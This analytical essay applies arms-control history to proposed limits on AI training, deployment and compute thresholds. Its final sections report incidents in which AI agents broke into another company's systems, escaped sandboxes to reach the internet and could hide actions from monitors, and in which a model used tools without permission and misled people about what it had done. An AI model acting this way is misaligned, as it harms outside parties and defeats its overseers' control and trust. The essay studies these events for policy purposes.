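Politics can also change what governments will accept, even when the technology stays the same. In a later book, Vaynman argues that social unrest and changes of leader can make arms control possible by making a rival's future behaviour uncertain. Governments that had relied on an informal understanding then seek a lightly monitored agreement as a hedge, while those that had expected deception risk one with intensive inspections. Many of the treaties of the early 1990s were made during such uncertainty, but the end of the Cold War changed so much else that the effect of uncertainty is hard to isolate.

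### Can inspectors tell forbidden work from permitted work?

Inspectors may see an activity clearly and still not know whether the rules allow it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies in 29 episodes to find out when civilian uses hinder arms control. It rates each technology on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use and on how widely armies and industry use it.

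Several things make a military use easier to recognise. The equipment may look different, factories may make it in a different way, or armies may deploy it in distinctive places. It also helps if converting a civilian version takes a long time. Wide use creates a separate problem, because an inspector who visits a shipyard to look for battleships will see much else besides. The two ratings give four combinations:

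| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: limits that states check from outside, or with restricted visits |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections that states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

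Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right combination a "dead zone" because inspectors would need to see a great deal, and what they saw would reveal too many other secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe draw some of their best evidence from rockets, because the technology changed while the two rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the superpowers tried and failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because a military rocket was still hard to tell from a space launcher. By the 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos at isolated sites, while civilian rockets stood on open launch pads, and the two governments agreed on limits. The superpowers' forces were also closer to equal by then, and satellites took better pictures. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets would have become easier to tell apart anyway, but all three changes made agreement easier.

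Vaynman and Volpe cite anti-satellite weapons as a failure because the superpowers never agreed to limit them, while Scharre and Lamberth count them as a success because both sides held back without an agreement. Neither is wrong on the facts, but anyone who counts successes has to decide whether restraint without a treaty qualifies.

This explanation fits chemical and biological weapons less well. Vaynman and Volpe note that both kinds of weapon are rare in armies, while the related civilian industries are widespread. Yet only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Biological weapons may be harder to control because a government could convert a civilian plant to make them faster and would have less to hide.

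Careful wording can draw a clear line where the technology does not. The treaty banning cluster munitions defines them to exclude weapons that contain fewer than ten bomblets, if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, aims at a single target and can disable itself. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Australia made sure that the definition would spare an anti-tank shell it owned. Such exclusions let governments sign while campaigners keep a simple slogan to defend, "No cluster munitions".

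Detailed definitions work less well for a technology that is still changing, because the drafters have to guess what it will become. Scharre and Lamberth recommend defining new weapons by their purpose, as diplomats did with lasers "specifically designed" to blind. A rule about purpose does not go out of date, but outsiders have to judge intentions, as they do under the Biological Weapons Convention.

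### How many people have to comply, and what can they do instead?

An agreement is usually easier to keep if few parties can break it. The longest-lasting successful restriction in Scharre and Lamberth's appendix depended on only one government. In 1607 Japan's new rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, ordered all gunsmiths to move to Nagahama, where they needed official permission to fill an order. Two years later the government began paying them salaries whether or not they made guns. Output fell to a few dozen large guns one year and 250 to 300 small ones the next, for a warrior class of about half a million. Japan did without modern firearms for some 250 years.

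The popes had far less success with the crossbow, which they forbade Christians to use against each other in 1097 and again in 1139. A peasant with little training could kill an armoured knight with a crossbow, and any ruler who gave up the weapon risked facing an enemy who still used it. Crossbows were in widespread use by the end of the twelfth century.

When a weapon is harder to make, fewer parties usually have to cooperate to restrict it. Scharre and Lamberth credit part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's success to the difficulty of building a nuclear bomb. The export rules on missiles have done worse because they also cover small uncrewed aircraft, which have spread quickly.

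Having few parties does not guarantee that a restriction will hold. In the 1970s the Biological Weapons Convention depended mainly on two superpowers, and one of them, the Soviet Union, cheated on a huge scale. Restrictions with many parties can also hold, as the Montreal Protocol has, though every member of the United Nations joined it.

Substitutes help explain why so many countries could join the bans. Refrigerator makers could buy other chemicals, and armies could use dazzlers instead of lasers that blind. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-edged bayonet after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed prisoners who carried one. Soldiers could presumably use an ordinary blade instead, but navies had no such substitute for submarines.

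A good substitute can also allow much of what a ban was meant to stop. After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, underground nuclear tests replaced open-air ones, and warhead development continued. A restriction can therefore be easy for a government to obey because it does little to slow the technology.

### When does the benefit arrive?

Visibility, clear boundaries and a small number of parties mainly help to explain compliance. Whether a restriction slows development also depends on when the people paying for the work get something back. A simple inequality, made up here as an illustration and not taken from any study, shows why. Development continues if:

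B + qA > C

C is the cost of the work, B is the benefit a developer gets before the restricted stage, and A is the benefit from that stage onwards. The developer gets A only by evading or outlasting the ban, which has probability q.

Suppose A is 100, C is 10 and q is 0.05, so the developer can expect only 5 from the restricted stage and everything after it. If B is 2, the total is 7, which is less than C, and the work stops. If B is 20, the total is 25, which is more than C, and the work continues, although the ban is just as strict and just as hard to evade.

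Supersonic airliners resemble the first case. A private company earned almost nothing until airlines could fly its aircraft, so a ban on one kind of flight discouraged work that remained legal. Investors returned when repeal began to look possible, which raised q. If B is 2, the work becomes worthwhile once q passes 8 percent. Drugs for rare diseases had the same problem, so Congress lowered C with tax credits and raised A with a period without competition.

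Poison gas is closer to the second case, because governments could still use their stockpiles to deter an enemy under the Geneva Protocol. Blinding lasers are much less useful as a deterrent, so banning their use removed most of the reason to build them.

Full-chain bans are meant to remove the early benefit as well, by forbidding people to make or own the weapon. This works only if the chance of evading the ban stays low. Biopreparat's managers could expect to evade it for years because no inspector had the right to enter their buildings.

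The inequality also shows why a late ban may not stop a weapon that could decide a war. If A is 1,000 instead of 100, even a 5 percent chance of using the weapon is worth 50, which justifies the work even without any early benefit.

Nobody recorded B or q at the time, so it is easy to adjust these numbers afterwards to fit any outcome. The argument does have some independent support. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas's survey of technologies that governments or companies delayed or dropped, lists conditions that seem to have made restraint easier. They include control by a single institution, public dislike of the technology, and a long and uncertain path to the finished product with "no intermediate profitable use cases".

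### The technologies that nobody built

Maas mainly argues that histories of technology leave out most cases of restraint. People remember the weapons that armies used and the treaties that failed, but pay little attention to abandoned plans. His examples include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a ten-thousand-megaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed. By his count, governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. If many such cases are missing from the record, anyone who studies only famous bans will be too pessimistic about restraint.

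The usual objection is that people dropped many of these ideas because they were expensive or would not have worked. Maas accepts that this was sometimes the reason but warns against assuming it, because it is easy to believe that an abandoned project could never have succeeded. Both points are fair, so the number of real cases of restraint is very uncertain.

The cause is hard to identify in some of his own examples. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring. The batteries of the time also stored little energy, which would have mattered to anyone planning a long drive. He credits treaties with ending American attempts to control the weather during the Vietnam War, but the weather-control flights stopped in 1972, four years before governments agreed on the treaty against them.

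He also writes that investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. If that is right, belief in a ban was enough to hold back a useful machine for longer than most real bans have lasted.

### What happens when a ban ends?

Clear examples of a technology advancing rapidly once it became legal again are hard to find. If bans only delay progress, such rapid advances should follow, particularly when the technology's components have improved during the ban.

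The world land speed record comes close to showing a technology catching up quickly after a restriction ends. Drivers set no new record between 1939 and 1947 and made little further progress until 1963, when a car with a jet engine began two years of rapid gains. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the pause. But the interruption was caused by the Second World War rather than a ban, and the gains did not quite reach the old trend. When Prohibition ended in 1933, Americans drank less than they had before it began in 1920, which does not suggest that production had suddenly become much cheaper.

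There are several likely reasons. Governments rarely lift a restriction all at once. For example, the pause on recombinant DNA was followed by years of strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields during a long ban. Components may also improve more slowly if the banned product was one of their main markets. But so few bans have ended completely that the lack of examples proves little.

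Two cases do show a rapid recovery. After the Soviet Union abandoned the nuclear test moratorium in 1961, it quickly made up for the tests it had missed because its designers had kept working during the moratorium. Japan had done almost no work on guns for two centuries when an American naval squadron entered Tokyo Bay in 1853. The ships' guns fired 64-pound shot, while the Japanese coastal cannons fired six- to eight-pound shot. The shogunate fell in 1867, and by the end of the century Japan's forces matched those of the European powers. Japan could catch up because other countries had kept developing the weapons it had given up.

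## How far do these precedents apply to AI training and release?

People who want to restrict AI must decide which stage a rule should apply to, as diplomats did with gas, mines and nuclear tests. A company trains an AI model by having computers process huge amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Further training, known as post-training, shapes how the model behaves. The company then tests the model, usually lets its own staff use it, and releases it, either by selling access or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Inference means running a finished model. A training moratorium would halt the training of models above some threshold, while a deployment freeze would halt new releases but let training continue.

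### From open letters to the AI Act

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced a pause. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until the work had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. The statement did not specify which training runs would count as developing superintelligence.

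*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would limit AI training by the number of arithmetic operations used, which officials could measure. For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, it would ban post-training that used more than 10²³ operations. It would also restrict research into more efficient methods. People could keep running the old models, since many of the weights are public and nobody could recall them. The Montreal Protocol similarly let owners keep their old refrigerators, but model weights can be copied and refrigerators can't.

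Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to be able to halt both the development and the deployment of the most advanced systems. Other proposals would require approval, as drug regulation does. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that the largest projects need approval twice, once before training and again before deployment.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly regulates AI that companies sell or put to use, and exempts much of the development work that comes before.

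| Proposal or law | Restricted stage | What stays legal | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4's level | Smaller training runs; existing products | After at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development | AI short of superintelligence | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Large training runs; some research | Running existing models; small training runs | No fixed date; officials can adjust the thresholds |
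| "FDA for AI" | Release, and in some versions training | Work below the size that needs approval | For each model, on approval |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Sale and use | Most research and testing beforehand | No end date |

### Why start with training?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments can restrict training far more easily than use. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours an eventual halt. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make almost all the best chips. Governments therefore have a reasonable chance of finding and counting large training sites, somewhat as they do with uranium enrichment plants.

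Under Barnett's plan, governments would ban training runs above a set size and move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into data centres where devices would monitor what the chips were doing. Officials would track new chips from the factory so that none went elsewhere. Governments would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and each country would let the others check its compliance.

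The other half of the argument is that a trained model is very hard to get rid of. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also routinely creates many copies, on different chips and in saved checkpoints. A company could delete a dangerous model, but it could not prove to a foreign government that no copy remained. Inspectors could count Russia's chemical shells and watch workers destroy them, but a government that secretly kept one copy of a model could soon make as many as it liked, as it could with a sample of a germ. Its breakout time would be the time needed to load the file onto suitable chips.

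This is a strong argument for acting before a dangerous model exists, but a training ban could still be hard to enforce. Barnett concedes that smugglers already move chips outside official records and that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast. Governments expecting a ban might also stockpile chips first, much as the nuclear powers rushed through a last round of tests before the 1958 moratorium.

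### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

A limit on training operations restricts a quantity that officials can measure, but what they care about is what the model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If that continues, a fixed limit stops working after:

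years = log(operations needed today ÷ operations allowed) ÷ log(yearly improvement factor)

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today and the law allows 10²⁴. Developers could train it legally once the number of operations required fell by a factor of 100, which would take about 4.2 years at the slowest estimate and a little over 13 months at the fastest. With estimates this far apart, legislators could not know how long their rule would remain effective.

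Officials could keep lowering the limit on computing power used for training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts lower it whenever a new model matches an older one on broad tests while using less computing power. But each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rule. Barnett thinks such limits would become unworkable if a single consumer chip were eventually enough to train these models.

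Restricting research would slow this down, but diplomats left research out of the Biological Weapons Convention. Barnett suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly. So few people can advance the most capable models that a government might struggle to recruit them in secret. But a researcher can take knowledge of an efficient training method abroad or keep quiet about it. Biologists could enforce their 1974 pause partly because they all wanted to publish, whereas AI companies can profit from methods they never publish. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, interviewing people will reveal much less.

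Developers can also use known methods to get around a training limit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: adapting a smaller trained model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, and running a finished model for longer on each problem. In Ansari's example, a model that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if it made many attempts at each answer. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, so the presumption would not cover this model.

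*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a compute threshold should count computing done after the main training run. The review describes a threshold as an "initial filter" for models that deserve a closer look. That is a reasonable use, because the system can still work if the filter misses some models. A ban that depends entirely on the threshold has much less room for error.

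### What inspectors would have to see

The chips that train a model can also run one, so a data centre serving customers may look much like one carrying out a forbidden training run. Running the model is also a large part of reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and the computers adjust its weights according to how well it does.

Inspectors could settle the matter by looking at the code and data, but those are what companies and armed forces most want to protect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let the treaty's staff see the data in monitored runs, with access logs and other safeguards against leaks of trade secrets, medical records and classified material. These protections might satisfy a bank, but a defence ministry would worry that inspectors would remember secrets they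 had seen. Coe and Vaynman found that governments often refuse arms control for this reason. AI also combines widespread civilian use with military uses that are hard to recognise, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone".

Barnett suggests using devices that could distinguish training from inference while revealing little else, but admits that current versions are prototypes and would have to withstand attacks by governments. If nobody trusted the devices, countries could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm that the chips had no power. This would largely avoid exposing secrets, because an inspector would learn almost nothing from an idle machine. But it would also stop all the chips' harmless work, which would make the agreement far more expensive.

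Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear forces despite deep mistrust. But by then long-range missiles looked quite different from civilian rockets and stood at isolated sites. The precedent shows that rivals can accept inspectors, though it does not show how inspectors could tell one computation from another.

### Governing models in operation

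Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, argues that regulators should pay more attention to models in use. He rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control them. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major company already runs commercially. But he rates only whether the technology exists, not whether it would satisfy a regulator or resist an attack. The ratings are largely his own judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

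The fifteen are useful mainly against ordinary customers, when the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a capable government that runs a model itself. Anyone who can retrain a model can remove the safeguards built into it, although a cloud company could still cut off that person's account. If the weights are public, people can run the model on their own machines, where no cloud company can intervene.

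Ansari's results therefore support much of Barnett's case. Both think that controls on use fail against a determined state with its own copy, the danger that worries Barnett most. Ansari's evidence suggests that these controls work better against crime and misuse by customers, which a training limit would do little to prevent once a model was on sale. He also calls training thresholds necessary but not sufficient. Barnett accepts that governments would have to monitor inference if anyone trained a catastrophically dangerous model. And if a model becomes dangerous only when it works for a very long time on thousands of chips, it would need the same large data centres that regulators would already be monitoring under a training ban.

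Monitoring how people use AI models would intrude on their privacy much more than monitoring training would. A training run involves one developer, whereas millions of people send questions to a finished model, some of them about their health or their marriages.

### Would an FDA for AI have enough power?

The FDA influences drug research because a company earns nothing from a new drug until the FDA allows its sale. But an AI company can benefit from a model as soon as its own staff start using it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites an estimate that companies' best internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones.

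A company's most valuable internal use of a model may be building the next one. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic chose what "led" meant and used its own models to do the rating, and people supervised the work. OpenAI's results were more modest. Its AI agents needed human help at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and they rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The benefit from internal use therefore seems substantial, but it still depends on human researchers.

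A ban on sale would still hurt AI companies' finances. Leading models are very expensive to train, and in November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors would be unlikely to accept that price if the company could not sell its models. Requiring approval before sale could therefore slow a company that relied on customers, though less than it slows a drug company. It would have little effect on a government laboratory, or on a company rich enough to keep its best model to itself for a year or two.

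Reviewing only products for sale would also come too late for accidents during development. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said that the model mainly responsible was for internal research and was never meant for release. A regulator that reviewed only products for sale would therefore never have seen it. A drug compound in a laboratory rarely harms anyone outside the building, but this model harmed another company while it was still in development.

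Drug law partly addresses this problem by requiring a separate check before the first human trial. The two checks in *Certified Safe* would work similarly. But between the two checks, a company would still have a finished model and would be tempted to use it internally. The regulator would need a rule for internal use and a way to detect it.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raised another problem: the product is hard to define. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but a customer can retrain an approved AI model, or connect it to a bank account and a web browser, and end up with something the regulator never tested. The FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, but each has a specified medical purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks.

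### The research exemption in the AI Act

The EU faced a similar problem when it decided at what stage the AI Act should begin to apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before a company markets it or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, even once they are in service. Neither provision makes clear whether the Act applies to a model that a company never sells but that its staff use every day.

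Pistillo regards this as an open question but thinks the Act covers most internal use. To be useful at work, a model usually has to be part of a larger system with access to tools and data. If the company puts that system into service for itself, the Act's preamble suggests that the model counts as marketed. But the same preamble exempts models that companies use for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. A company that used a model to write the code for its next product would probably struggle to meet the first condition.

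The Act also doesn't define scientific research. Pistillo borrows from the EU's law on chemicals, which treats work as scientific research if it is experimental, takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, while getting chips to train commercial models faster would be product development. Size is an uncertain guide because some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at CERN's particle collider. Purpose isn't much better, since an experiment may become a training method the following year. The Biological Weapons Convention has had the same difficulty separating research from development for half a century.

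Lawmakers can avoid some of this by explicitly covering internal use in the law. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own use of their most advanced models.

### What happened when OpenAI stopped

After the Hugging Face break-in in 2026, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that pause, while smaller runs continued, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

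In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training and internal use of its leading models on 1 October, after 11 days. By then it had cut off internet access and repaired flaws that its own test agents had found. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that had examined OpenAI's systems earlier in the year, found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the fixes.

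OpenAI also stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In late September it announced that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". In tests the model had tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more likely than its predecessor to mislead people about what it had done. OpenAI could still use the model's base for further training, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

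Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra kept one flawed product from customers but appears to have delayed OpenAI's progress by less than two months. The training pauses probably burdened the company more, since OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security work. Even so, OpenAI said that the summer pause "did not halt all research", just as nuclear weapons designers kept working during the test moratorium of 1958.

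These decisions show that a large developer can interrupt training and resume it within weeks. They are weak evidence about how companies would respond to binding rules. OpenAI chose what to stop, decided when it had done enough, and had its own reasons to fix systems that its agents could escape from. Outsiders learned most of the details from the company. A law might last for years and apply to developers who thought it pointless, who would have more reason to evade it. But a law could be easier to accept in one way, because it could stop all developers, whereas a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals.

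### Are nuclear weapons and biology the wrong comparisons?

Some researchers think nuclear history is a misleading guide to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on this history and sets out the critics' reasons. AI has uses across the economy, whereas a nuclear weapon has one purpose. AI is also digital and harder to detect, and private companies do much of the research. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. The critics Hatz lists include Paul Scharre, whose survey with Lamberth is the main catalogue of past arms control.

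Most of these objections are sound, and the one about private companies also affects the lessons about compliance. The superpowers could order their own laboratories to stop testing, but a government that wanted to stop AI training would have to deal with companies that lobby it, employ its voters and may supply its army. The objection about detection is weaker for the largest training runs, because the buildings and electricity they need make them harder to hide.

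Hatz replies that comparing very different technologies can still be useful, because it may show what won't work. One of her examples is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which countries would have handed dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A limit on AI training could meet the same objection if it took effect while one country's companies were ahead, since everyone could keep the models they already had.

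Vermeer suggests choosing the precedent according to the kind of AI. If dangerous systems need expensive equipment that governments can monitor, an international regime like the one for nuclear technology may work. If they are dangerous but easy to obtain, he thinks the governance of genetic engineering is a better model. Falling training costs could make a system that once needed expensive equipment easy to obtain within a few years, so a government might have to change its approach before its treaty was ready.

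The comparison with genetic engineering has its own weaknesses. The biologists of 1974 were a small group with similar aims, and most of them worked in universities. Their main safeguard, required by the rules of 1976, was to use bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Those bacteria did not look for ways to escape, but OpenAI's test agents did when told to, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them break out of their restricted environments and reach the internet.
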